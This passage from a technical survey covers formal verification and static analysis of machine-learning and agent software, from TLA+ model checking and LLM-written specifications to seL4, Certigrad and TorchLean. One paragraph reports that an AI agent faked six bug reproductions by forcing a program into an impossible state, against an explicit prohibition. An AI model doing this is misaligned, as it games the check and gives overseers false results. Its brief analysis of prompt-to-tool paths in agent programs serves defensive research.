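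*Abstraction* removes detail that the property doesn't depend on. Replacing the distance with "present or not" reduces 50 million states to 18. If every step of the detailed system still has a counterpart in the simpler one, a safety property proved for the simpler system also holds for the detailed one. However, the simpler system can produce false alarms. For example, the real robot always passes through Slow before Stop when it approaches a shelf gradually, but the simpler system omits the distances and so allows a run straight from Drive to Stop.

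An engineer can also simplify a model by leaving out behaviour. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which language models write TLA+ models of existing code and TLC checks them. One of its targets was the Raft library from etcd, a widely used data store. Raft is a protocol for keeping identical records on several servers. To look for out-of-date reads, Specula switched off server crashes, allowed two read requests and reduced leader election to a single step. Any violation in such a reduced model is also a violation in the full one. But if the search finds nothing, a fault that requires a crash may still exist.

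*Symbolic search* represents sets of states as formulas instead of listing their members. The formula "the mode is Drive and the distance is below 3 metres" can describe millions of states, and the checker computes a new formula for all the states reachable from them in one step. Apalache is a symbolic checker for TLA+. The method works well when the sets have short descriptions, but the formulas can grow too large.

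*Bounded search* looks only at runs up to a chosen length. Let I(s) mean that s is the initial state and T(s, s′) that one step leads from s to s′. The robot can violate its property in three steps if some states satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ T(s₂, s₃) ∧ b(s₁) ∧ b(s₂) ∧ b(s₃).

An SMT solver can find the four states in the table above. If it searched only two steps, it would miss the violation. A bounded search therefore proves only that no run within its limit fails, unless the engineer can also show that longer runs reach no new states.

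In practice, short runs reveal many bugs. In the work on Specula, model checking exposed 200 bugs, and a search that checked shorter runs before longer ones found 187 of them. The median counterexample had 9 steps, and 90% had at most 18. Bugs that need much longer runs may be missing from these figures because the searches ran out of time first. In one module of CometBFT, software that keeps computers in agreement about a shared record, TLC visited 393 million distinct states.

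### Checking the agent's own program

Engineers can avoid having to show that the code matches a separate model by letting the checker run the code itself. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues built a checker called AJPF that does this for *rational agents*, which are decision programs with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A rule in such a program might be "if the goal is to join the convoy and the agent believes the leader has agreed, change lane". Because the program stores its beliefs and goals explicitly, engineers can check properties about the reasons for an action as well as the action itself. Farrell and colleagues note that explicit rules are usually easier to verify than learned components but don't scale as well.

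*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies AJPF to platoons, which are convoys of vehicles behind a lead vehicle with a human driver. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader, which instructs another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres. After the leader agrees, the joining vehicle's driver changes lane manually. The automatic speed control then closes the distance, and the automatic steering takes over once the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away.

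Feedback controllers keep each vehicle at its distance and in its lane, and Kamali and colleagues left these to standard control theory. They checked the agent that decides when to join or leave the platoon and when to switch the controllers on. A typical property is that if a vehicle never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane. AJPF ran the agent's program with every combination of incoming messages and observations, which took around 12 hours.

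AJPF was too slow for a whole platoon and could not handle time, so the team divided the problem. To check the timing, they hand-built a separate model of a leader and three other vehicles and used Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks. They assumed, for example, that changing lane takes 15 to 25 seconds. They verified that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and each check took less than 3 seconds.

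Kamali and colleagues also proved that the two results combine. Let A be the real agent program and E its surroundings, including their timing. Let A′ be the simplified agent in the Uppaal model, and E′ the surroundings without deadlines, so that "the reply arrives within 3 seconds" becomes "the reply arrives eventually". The argument is:

- If A running in E′ satisfies the decision property, so does A in E, because removing deadlines only adds possible runs.
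- If A′ running in E satisfies the timing property, so does A in E, because the agent's own computation has no timed behaviour and A′ sends and receives the same messages.

This works only because no property mixes belief and timing, as "the vehicle believes that the gap will open within 5 seconds" would. It also requires A′, which the team built by hand, to match A. To connect them, the team derived properties from the timing model and checked those properties on the real program.

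The 12-hour result applies to the code that runs the vehicles in simulation, which the team was also putting into a real vehicle. That is a considerable advantage over a result about a separate model. But the result covers only what the agent decides given its beliefs. If a faulty sensor makes the agent believe it is in the correct lane, it can switch on automatic control in the wrong lane without violating any of the properties, much as the robot's network can stay within its limit while d is wrong.

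The agent also lacked two procedures, one for keeping the platoon safe when messages are temporarily late and one for dissolving the platoon when it can't recover from the delay. With these added, AJPF could not verify any property. This gap is serious because hand-written decision logic tends to fail when messages are late or lost, as the robot's does. The run times are from ten years ago, and both software and computers have improved since, but each new kind of message still multiplies the number of combinations.

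### Adding likelihoods

A TLA+ model specifies which runs can happen but deliberately leaves out how likely each event is. This suits a property that must never fail. But if the sensor's radio link sometimes loses messages, no design can guarantee that the robot slows in time, and it is then useful to know how often it doesn't.

*Probabilistic model checking* attaches a probability to each transition. If p(s) is the probability of eventually reaching a bad state from state s, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ in one step, then p is 1 in the bad states, 0 in states that cannot reach one, and elsewhere

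p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all possible next states s′.

There is one such equation for each state, and the checker solves them together. If some choices, such as when obstacles appear, have no known probability, it can compute the highest probability of failure over all ways of making them.

Suppose the repaired robot's link loses each message with probability 0.01, independently of the others. An obstacle appears while the slot holds "clear". The robot is still driving after two steps only if the link loses the first "obstacle" message, which has probability 0.01. It is still driving after three steps only if the link loses the first two, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But radio interference often lasts longer than one message. If the chance of losing a message rises to 0.5 when the link has just lost one, the three-step probability becomes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, fifty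 times higher. Both calculations are exact, but someone has to measure the link to know which one applies.

### Does the formal model match the code?

Most model checking uses a formal model separate from the code, like the robot's 18-state model, so a programmer can change the code without updating the model. Wayne (2026), who has taught and promoted TLA+ for years, warns in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that correct designs don't automatically become correct code. For example, researchers have proved the Raft protocol correct, but the testing company Antithesis reports bugs in every major implementation it has tested. Many of these implementations change the protocol for speed or add features that the proofs don't cover.

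If a formal model allows something the code never does, the checker may raise a false alarm, which an engineer can discover by trying to reproduce the run. If the model omits something the code does, the checker may prove a property that the code violates. For example, if the robot's engineer had assumed a queue that never drops messages, the model would have satisfied the two-step property while the robot failed it.

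*Trace checking*, also called trace validation, looks for this second kind of disagreement. Engineers make the program log each action and the values of the relevant variables as it runs. A checker such as TLC then tests whether the formal model contains a path that matches the log. For the robot, the log would include a step in which the slot held "clear", an "obstacle" message arrived, and the slot was empty afterwards. A model of a queue that never drops messages has no such step, so the check would fail there.

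The check covers only what the program did in the recorded runs. If no message reached a full slot during logging, the wrong model would pass. A model that allows everything would also pass, because it has a path for any recorded run. This matters when a language model repairs a formal model after a failed trace check. In one case that Cheng, Su and colleagues describe, the repair let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message arrived. This matched the recorded run, but it also allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Specula caught the mistake because it also checks each repaired model against the protocol's safety properties.

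### Formal models written by language models

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can write TLA+ models of real systems. Its eleven systems range from a 213-line lock in an operating system to the 5,360 lines that ZooKeeper, a coordination service, uses to elect a leader. The benchmark measures whether the TLA+ is well formed, how much of it runs, whether it conforms to the code, and whether it satisfies properties that the system should have. The conformance score is the share of the program's logged actions that trace checking covers without finding a mismatch.

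In 2025, language models handled the lock well, but when they wrote a model of etcd's Raft library directly from the code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance check, where it scored 7.7%. The same research group later reported in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* that newer language models scored near 100% for syntax but averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for the required properties.

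The errors show that a model with good syntax can still fail to match the code. Asked for a model of etcd's library, Claude produced essentially the one printed in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper kept both a peer's old vote and its new one, whereas real servers replace the old vote, so the model contained states that never occur. It also rejected messages from later election rounds. Real servers update their own round number and then process such messages, so the model left out something that happens in every election.

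Scores have since risen sharply, mainly because newer methods return errors to the language model for correction. Cheng, Su and colleagues used the same measures to test Claude Opus 4.8 on five other systems. It scored 70% for conformance as an ordinary coding agent and only 75% with the standard TLA+ tools added. It scored 100% with Specula, which repeats trace checking, model checking and repair until the results agree. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51% with Specula, so the method also needs a capable language model.

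A score of 100% means that the recorded runs showed no mismatch between the formal models and the code, not that the two match completely. Specula also repairs its models against the same kind of check that produces the score. A review of the benchmark, also titled *SysMoBench* (2026), objects that five of its seven distributed systems are variants of one problem, getting several computers to agree. Good scores on those systems are weak evidence that a formal model of a robot's decision program would match its code.

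The bugs are better evidence that Specula's models are useful, because Specula tries to reproduce each violation in the real program by forcing it through the counterexample's sequence of events. Across 48 systems it found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. The team reported 89 to developers, who had confirmed 68 when the paper appeared. One bug was in a proposed change to the library that the GCC compiler uses for parallel programs. When a group of threads moved on to its next round of work, the code could erase a request to cancel, so some threads stopped while others carried on. Checking a system took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57.

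Even the reproduction step needs supervision. When the team used Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached this step. The agent failed to reproduce 33 and correctly rejected them, but it made the other six reproduce by forcing the running program into an impossible state. The team had explicitly forbidden this, and Opus 4.8 never did it.

In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, reported a similar success with the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the SDK in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. From a couple of short prompts, he got 16 pull requests (proposed code changes) that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events).

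This result is compatible with the poor conformance scores because finding bugs requires a much less accurate formal model than proving there are none. A model that misrepresents half of a program can still reveal a real fault in the other half, and a programmer can confirm the fault in the code. As with requirements in FRET, writing the formal version also forces decisions, such as whether a second message can arrive before the program has finished with the first. The 16 fixes therefore show that formalising the code was a productive way to look for errors, but not how many errors remain. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does verification work, say the exercise can't yet establish whether the code is correct. The average conformance of 46% is more relevant to that question, because a clean result from such a model would be very weak evidence that the code is correct.

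Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes an attempt to prove models safe and check that real code conforms to them. Its engineers had Claude Fable 5.2 write TLA+ models of the Raft libraries from etcd and from the software company HashiCorp. People reviewed the safety properties and decided which features to include. The engineers then alternated between model checking, running tests on the real libraries and attempting proofs, which exposed bugs in the code and gaps in the models. They fixed these until they could prove each model's core safety properties and every test run conformed to the model. The proofs cover only the features the engineers modelled, with their fixes applied. Because the models were checked against the code only through test runs, the libraries could still depart from them in a situation no run has produced.

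## Static analysis of the source code

Static analysis examines the source code directly, so it doesn't need a separate model that might not match the code. The analyser still needs an accurate description of what each operation and library function does, and many of the failures below come from gaps in those descriptions.

### Running a program on sets of values

The main sound method is *abstract interpretation*. The analyser goes through the program and tracks a set of possible values for each variable instead of a single value. The set is often an interval, because an interval takes only two numbers to store. If a distance is in [0, 12] and the program subtracts 1, the result is in [−1, 11]. Where two branches meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that covers the values from both. If one branch sets the robot's speed to 0 and the other sets it to something between 0.5 and 1.5,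 the speed afterwards is in [0, 1.5]. This interval includes 0.2, which the program never produces. But the intervals always include every value the program can produce, so if none of them contains a bad value, no run can produce one.

Loops need an extra step. Suppose the robot keeps its last 100 distance readings in an array, at positions 0 to 99, and reads them in a loop:

i = 0; while i < 100: read position i, then add 1 to i.

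The interval for i starts as [0, 0], grows to [0, 1] after one round and to [0, 2] after two. Following it to the end would take 100 rounds, and with a loop that has no fixed limit the analyser might never finish. When the upper end keeps growing, the analyser therefore *widens* the interval by replacing that end with infinity, giving [0, ∞). Another round produces nothing outside this interval, so the search can stop. A final pass recovers some precision by applying the loop condition, which lets only values below 100 into the loop. This puts i in [0, 99] when the program reads the array, so every read is inside it. If the programmer had written i ≤ 100, the interval would be [0, 100], and the analyser would warn that the program may read position 100, which doesn't exist.

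### True alarms and false alarms

Before the speed network receives a reading, the robot's program rescales it by subtracting the average of the training examples and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If the analyser can establish only that the standard deviation is in [0, 10], it raises an alarm because the program may divide by 0. The alarm is correct, since the standard deviation of the load is 0 if the robot carried the same 20-kilogram load in every training example. Programmers usually prevent this fault by adding a small constant, such as 0.00001, to the divisor. The divisor is then in [0.00001, 10.00001], so the program cannot divide by 0 and the analyser no longer raises the alarm.

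Interval analysis can raise false alarms because intervals don't record how values are related. Suppose a program computes 1/(x − x + 1), with x in [0, 10]. The divisor is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two x's as separate numbers. It therefore calculates that x − x is between 0 − 10 and 10 − 0, which puts the divisor in [−9, 11]. This range contains 0, so the analyser raises an alarm. Real code can cause the same problem in less obvious ways. For example, the largest of several readings minus the smallest is never negative, but an analyser that records only that both are in [0, 10] computes a difference as low as −10. Some analysers also track relations between variables, such as "a is at least b", which removes many false alarms but takes more time and memory.

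A sound analyser has to raise an alarm whenever it can't exclude an error, and programmers who receive hundreds of false alarms tend to ignore the true ones. Many tools are therefore *bug-finders*, which raise fewer false alarms but miss some faults. A clean report proves that the errors a tool covers can't occur only if the tool is sound.

### Shape errors

Programs that train neural networks mostly pass around *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers with a shape, such as 64 × 784 for 64 images of 784 pixels each. Multiplying a 64 × 120 array by an 80 × 10 array is an error because 120 and 80 differ. Python normally reports the error only when it runs that line, which may be hours into training.

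*A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) presents PyTea, which looks for these errors in programs that use PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. PyTea follows the paths through the program and collects the condition that each operation places on its inputs. For matrix multiplication, the number of columns in the first array must equal the number of rows in the second. An SMT solver then looks for an input that breaks one of the conditions. PyTea writes out loops of fixed length in full rather than widening them, and for the loop over the training data it checks only two cases, a full batch of examples and a smaller one left over at the end. For example, a set of 60,000 images in batches of 64 leaves 32 over, so a program that assumes every batch has 64 images runs through 937 batches and crashes on the last.

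Jhoo and colleagues planted a shape error in each of 11 example projects that PyTorch's developers publish. PyTea found six of these errors in the unmodified projects and three more after the team bypassed some complicated data preparation. It could not analyse the other two projects, which depend on libraries it doesn't support. It also found all six errors that the team collected from a programmers' question site. It raised no false alarms and took less than three seconds per project. However, the planted errors were all of one simple kind, so they are weak evidence about how much PyTea misses. The team calls it "a bug-finder, not a verifier". It can miss an error when the shape of one tensor depends on the values in another.

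Newer tools build shapes into a language's types, which a checker examines before the program runs. Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes* describes an experimental feature of a Python type checker that follows shapes through PyTorch and two similar libraries. Lean's types can also enforce shapes. Neither PyTea nor a type checker for Python examines PyTorch's own C++ code. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) describes a bug in which PyTorch's Python layer passed on tensors with a combination of dimensions that its C++ layer wasn't written to handle. Existing analysers missed the bug, and the paper proposes using language models to examine both layers together.

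### Numerical faults

When a neural network divides by zero, the program often keeps running with a result of infinity or a special value called "not a number", which spreads through later calculations. DEBAR uses intervals to check a network's architecture, meaning its operations and their order, for such faults before training has fixed the weights. *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends DEBAR in a tool called RANUM.

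In one example, RANUM analyzes a program with two inputs, a 2 × 2 array of weights and two added constants, with every number in [−10, 10]. Each result of the multiplication is the sum of two products in [−100, 100], so it lies in [−200, 200]. Adding the constant widens the range to [−210, 210]. The softmax function then turns the two results into probabilities in [0, 1], and the program takes their logarithms. RANUM raises an alarm because this range includes 0, whose logarithm is undefined.

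This is not a false alarm, because rounding can make softmax give exactly 0. Without rounding it never would, since it divides one positive number by a sum of positive numbers. RANUM also searches for a failing case, and it found weights and inputs that make the two results 100.9 and −100.9. The smaller probability is then about 10^-88, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer rounds it to 0.

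On 63 real programs with 79 known defects, RANUM found all 79 and DEBAR found 48. DEBAR missed the rest because it can't handle PyTorch programs, in which the sequence of operations may change from run to run. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from a list of known defects, because an extra alarm could be false or could be a new defect. RANUM partly addresses this gap by searching for failing cases. In 93% of attempts on the known defects, it found a training example that would lead to bad weights and an input that would then cause the failure.

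Testing can match this record on known faults. *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (2025) presents a fuzzer, a program that runs code on inputs chosen to make it fail. The fuzzer found the same 79 defects, and 13 bugs in 15 other programs. But a fault may still exist when the fuzzer finds nothing, whereas RANUM can use its intervals to prove that there is no fault for the ranges the user has specified.

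### Test data that leaks into training

Some faults produce no error, only a test score that is too high. A network's score is meaningful only if the test examples had no influence on its training. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers each and random yes-or-no labels, where nothing should do better than 50%. The example program uses all the rows to pick the 25 columns that best match the labels before it separates training rows from test rows, so it reports 76% accuracy.

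The analyser follows each data set through the program. It distinguishes operations that process one row at a time from those that combine rows, such as computing an average or choosing columns. If a combining operation carries information from test rows into the training data, the analyser raises an alarm. It also checks whether the program trains directly on test rows, or uses the same test rows repeatedly to choose between networks.

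The team tested the analyser on notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results. They labelled 100 by hand, of which the analyser could process 94. Of its 41 alarms, 40 were true, but it missed 19 of 59 leaks, six of them because of unsupported libraries. It also flagged 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. The real share is probably higher, because the analyser misses many leaks and the team found leaks in 40 of the 100 notebooks they labelled.

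This bug-finder raises few false alarms but misses many bugs. *LeakageDetector* (2025) describes an alternative that uses abstract interpretation to verify that a notebook has no leakage, which its developers evaluated on 2,111 notebooks. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds leakage detection to a popular code editor and suggests fixes.

### Programs that run agents

An agent program lets a language model decide which tools to call, such as a web search or an email service. No analyser can predict the model's choices, so the AgentFlow tool (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the model may do anything the program permits. AgentFlow draws a graph of the agents, prompts, tools, stored memory and approval steps, then looks for paths by which text from a prompt could reach a call to a sensitive tool. In one example, an agent that searches the web can hand its work to a second agent that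 sends email. Neither step appears in the source code as an ordinary function call, so a general-purpose analyser would miss the connection.

AgentFlow flagged 238 of 5,399 public programs. The researchers inspected 100 of its reports and judged 73 to be real risks. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path existed but led to a fairly harmless tool, such as one that could only read from a database. The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine missed risks. Many of these involved code that programmers had written in place of the standard building blocks. An analyser that assumes the worst about the language model can therefore still overlook a path, so this assumption is not enough to make it sound.

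A related tool, IAL-Scan, looks for agents that may never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that continues as long as the language model outputs another web search request. Each round lengthens the text that the model must process, and the program doesn't limit the number of rounds. IAL-Scan made 74 reports on 6,549 projects, and the team confirmed 68. Its false-alarm rate of 8% is well below AgentFlow's 27%, probably in part because a missing limit is easier to recognise than a dangerous tool. Yang and colleagues' leak detector had a rate of only 2%, but this is based on just 41 alarms.

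*Agents as Software* (2026) suggests checking prompts as well as code before an agent runs, for instance to see whether they specify when the agent should ask for clarification. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, use a language model as the analyser. Their method splits a question about a program into small claims, records the model's judgement of each on a fixed scale, and uses earlier findings to direct later searches. It keeps track of findings in a similar way to abstract interpretation but lacks its soundness, because a language model's judgement can be wrong.

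### C code for small devices

The warehouse robot's processor may be too small to run Python, but tools such as onnx2c and keras2c can convert a trained network into plain C. In C, a program that writes past the end of an array can silently overwrite other data. In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) warn that invalid memory accesses and arithmetic overflows can make a network give wrong results, expose sensitive data or corrupt the system it runs on.

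Sound analysers can rule out many such errors, including reads and writes outside arrays, division by zero, integer overflow and the use of variables that have no value yet. *Bounded model checkers* such as CBMC and ESBMC can also do this for C code, by writing out each loop a limited number of times and searching the result for errors. They suit generated network code because the layer sizes usually fix the length of every loop, so the checker can write out the loops completely. If it then finds no error, this proves that the code has none of the errors it checks for. On a large network, the checker may run out of time or memory before it finishes.

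NeuroCodeBench tests a harder task, proving that the output is right. Its programs contain no memory errors, so the results don't measure how well the tools rule out crashes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version, which has 912 C programs. Each comes with a property that the team expects to hold or to fail, in some cases because they tried every possible 32-bit input. The team ran the 2024 versions of eight verifiers, with 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% of the programs, the wrong verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

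Size was one obstacle. On average, the verifiers solved 42% of the problems about single layers, which handled at most ten numbers. The networks most like the robot's have four to eight inputs and control simulated vehicles and similar systems. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 problems about these networks, and the other seven verifiers solved none.

Verifiers often lack an accurate description of mathematical functions such as the exponential. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. The team then supplied C code for these functions. With the code from one library, MUSL, nearly all of CBMC's false alarms disappeared on the 180 programs that call such functions, but the results on the other programs hardly changed. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, though it solved slightly fewer problems with the extra code. The whole team also works on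 ESBMC, but they used the released version without changes.

PeSCo, another of the verifiers, made a more serious mistake when it declared ten faulty programs safe. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC also wrongly passed many faulty programs because of a bug in one of its algorithms, which nobody noticed until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. An analyser is therefore part of the trusted base. Newer versions are not always better at these problems. ESBMC's 2025 version gave 231 right answers and ten wrong ones, and its 2026 version gave 114 right and none wrong.

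One of the benchmark's smallest programs shows why the C code is worth checking as well as the mathematics. It computes the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the result is 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.9374999 for x = 15.000003. If the robot's network used SoftSign, this kind of rounding could make it output a slightly higher speed for a heavier load, even though a proof about exact numbers had ruled that out.

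### What a clean report leaves open

Most of these analysers look for operations that are wrong in almost any program, such as reading outside an array or taking the logarithm of 0. They are not given a description of what a particular program is for.

Suppose the robot's training code adds up the gradients for a batch of examples and always divides by 64. On the leftover batch of 32, the average comes out half as large as it should be. Every tensor has the right shape, the divisor is never 0, no test data reaches the training, and the program runs to the end. A sound analyser correctly reports nothing. Freedom from crashes and shape errors does not show that a program computes the intended function. To catch this fault, somebody has to write down the intended function, which for gradients g₁ to gₙ is

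(g₁ + … + gₙ)/n, where n is the number of examples in this batch,

and then check the code against it for every n.

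## Proving code correct with a proof assistant

The formula for the average gradient is a complete specification, so an engineer can prove that the robot's training code satisfies it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the engineer writes the formula, the code and a proof that the code matches the formula for every batch size.

### From theorem to checked proof

The engineer first states the theorem, which the assistant displays as a goal. Commands called *tactics* then replace the goal with simpler goals that together imply it, until each one follows directly from a definition or a known theorem. The assistant builds a complete formal proof from these steps, and a small checking program accepts it only if every step follows the rules of logic. Either a person or a language model can choose the tactics, because a bad choice can only leave the engineer without a proof. The checking program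 is part of the trusted base, and an error in it could cause it to accept a false theorem.

Suppose the averaging code keeps a total and a count, both starting at 0. For each gradient in the batch, it adds the gradient to the total and 1 to the count. At the end it returns the total divided by the count. The theorem is:

for every n ≥ 1 and all gradients g₁ to gₙ, the code returns (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.

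The proof can't follow the loop round by round, because n has no upper limit. Instead, the engineer looks for a statement that holds after every round. Here it is that after k rounds the total is g₁ + … + gₖ and the count is k. This leaves three goals:

1. The statement holds at the start. With k = 0, the code has added nothing, and both numbers are 0.
2. If the statement holds after k rounds, it holds after k + 1. The next round adds gₖ₊₁ to the total and 1 to the count, which is what the statement requires.
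3. The statement gives the right answer at the end. After n rounds, the total divided by the count is (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.

Goals 1 and 2 establish the statement for every k, an argument called *induction*. If the code always divided by 64, both would still go through, but goal 3 would become

(g₁ + … + gₙ)/64 = (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n.

For a batch of 32, this is false unless the gradients add up to 0, so no proof exists. The goal that the engineer can't prove contains the wrong divisor.

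The condition n ≥ 1 is easy to overlook. Lean defines any number divided by 0 as 0, so it would accept the theorem even for an empty batch, whereas the running program would return "not a number". One safeguard is to build the condition into the function. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives the example of a division function with three inputs: two numbers and a proof that the second is not 0. Lean rejects any call without this proof. It removes the proofs when it compiles the program, so they don't slow the program down.

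### A whole operating-system kernel

seL4 is the usual benchmark for a proof about a whole system. It is an operating-system kernel, the central program that controls a computer's memory and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code can do only what the specification allows, a property called refinement.

Such a proof relates each state of the code to a state of the specification. Suppose the specification treats the robot's message queue as a list, while the C code stores it in a fixed-size array with a start position and a count. The engineer first defines which list the array, start position and count represent. The engineer then only has to prove that they initially represent the empty list, and that whenever the code adds or removes a message, the specification allows the matching change to the list. By induction, every run of the code matches a run that the specification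 allows.

The seL4 proof, written in Isabelle, connects an abstract description of the kernel's behaviour to the C code. The team also wrote a version in the programming language Haskell, which *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) describes as an executable specification. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The original proof covers 7,500 of the C lines, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the kernel. It is 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of C it covers, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

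Much of that effort went into research and tools that another project could reuse. NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the team worked, attributes 12 person-years to verifying the kernel itself. It estimates that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years, compared with 4 to 6 to engineer such a kernel conventionally.

Testing found 16 bugs, and verification found 160 in the C code. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, because the team spent only two months on testing and debugging. Verification also exposed about 150 errors in the design and about 150 in the specification, so roughly two-thirds of the errors it found were outside the code.

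A proof of this size also needs maintenance, because a change to the code can invalidate it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team kept the proof up to date while the kernel changed over almost a decade.

### Certigrad: gradients that are right on average

Training code is harder to specify than a message queue because its specification involves calculus and the program may draw random numbers. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) present Certigrad, the first machine-learning system developed with machine-checked proofs, which they wrote in Lean. They did this because bugs in training code are easy to miss. A wrong gradient can make training stall, but so can noisy data or a poor choice of network, and programmers tend to suspect those first. In one case involving Theano, a library then almost ten years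 old, developers agreed that a training failure was most likely an implementation error but had not found the cause.

Certigrad works on *stochastic computation graphs*, which are computation graphs where some operations draw random numbers. This makes the cost (the number that training tries to reduce) random too, so the aim is to reduce its expected value. Computing the gradient of that expected value exactly is usually impractical. The program instead runs the graph with one set of random draws and computes a gradient from that run. The theorem is that these sampled gradients are right on average:

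E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)].

Here g is the graph, θ is the number to be adjusted, X is the set of values in one random run, and bprop is Certigrad's gradient program. E is the average over all random runs, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to θ. Statisticians call such an estimate, whose average equals the true value, *unbiased*.

For example, suppose a graph draws z from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and its loss is (θ + z)². The expected loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. A single run gives 2(θ + z). At θ = 1, draws of 0.5 and −0.5 give gradients of 3 and 1, while the average over all draws is the true gradient, 2. If the program left out the factor of 2, a tester would have to average many runs and decide whether the difference was more than noise. An attempt to prove the program correct would fail regardless of the results of those runs.

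Selsam and colleagues illustrate a failed proof with the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). A programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean applies the known rules of differentiation, which leaves the goal

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

This is false except at x = 0, and the right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written.

The team wrote Certigrad's gradient program in the same way. They started with a program that always returned 0 and extended it wherever the proof got stuck, until they had a simple, slow version that they had proved correct. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results, and proved it equivalent to the slow one. Although the new code was short, the proof exposed a conceptual error and a syntactic error in it. The team also found that the theorem was missing conditions, such as that no two nodes in a graph may have the same identifier.

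The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Mathematics.** The team assumed the standard properties of real numbers, integrals and gradients instead of proving them. This is risky, because a single false assumption can make everything provable. For example, x/x = 1 without the condition x ≠ 0 leads to 0 = 1. The first draft deliberately left out some conditions on integrals. Adding them later made the theorem longer but required no change to the program.
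- **Exact arithmetic.** The theorem is about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, while the running program rounds.
- **Matrix operations.** Eigen, an ordinary C++ library, carries these out, and the team assumed that its results match the definitions in the proof.
- **Random numbers.** The team assumed that the code that samples from basic distributions, such as the bell curve, matches their formulas.

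Selsam and colleagues compared the speed of Certigrad and Google's TensorFlow by using each to train a small network on images of handwritten digits, on two processor cores. The training loss fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proofs add nothing to the running time, most of which goes into multiplying matrices, which the Eigen library does quickly. The result doesn't show how Certigrad would compare on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train most large networks.

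The theorem also takes the graph as given. If the robot's programmer had written the division by 64 into the cost, Certigrad would have correctly computed the gradient of the wrong cost.

### TorchLean: one graph to run and to reason about

Engineers who verify a network usually train it in PyTorch, export it to another format and analyse the exported version. If the export changes anything, the proof is about a different network from the one that runs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the same computation graph to run the network and to verify it. Each node is labelled with an operation, such as "matrix multiplication", that has one mathematical definition in Lean. That definition works with real numbers in proofs, with 32-bit numbers when the network runs, and with intervals when an engineer wants bounds on the output.

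In TorchLean, as in Certigrad, a tensor's type includes its shape, so Lean rejects a network whose layers don't fit together. In some operations, PyTorch silently repeats a small array to fit a larger one, which can hide a mistake. In TorchLean the programmer has to write this step explicitly. But the types record only sizes, so Lean can't catch a mistake that leaves the shape unchanged. If a batch has 10 examples with 10 scores each, Lean accepts an accidental swap of rows and columns.

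TorchLean's central theorem is about *reverse-mode differentiation* (backpropagation), the standard way of computing gradients. The program runs the graph forwards, storing every value, then works backwards from the output to find how strongly each value affects the result. If a value is used in several places, the program must add up its effects. In x · x, for example, each of the two inputs contributes x, so the derivative is 2x. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would wrongly return x.

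Let f be the function that the graph computes, and let s give a weight to each of its outputs. The theorem is

backprop(x, s) = Df(x)ᵀ s,

where Df(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. For a single output with weight 1, the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient. George and colleagues prove this once for all graphs, by combining proofs about the individual operations. Someone who adds an operation has to prove only that its own derivative rule is correct.

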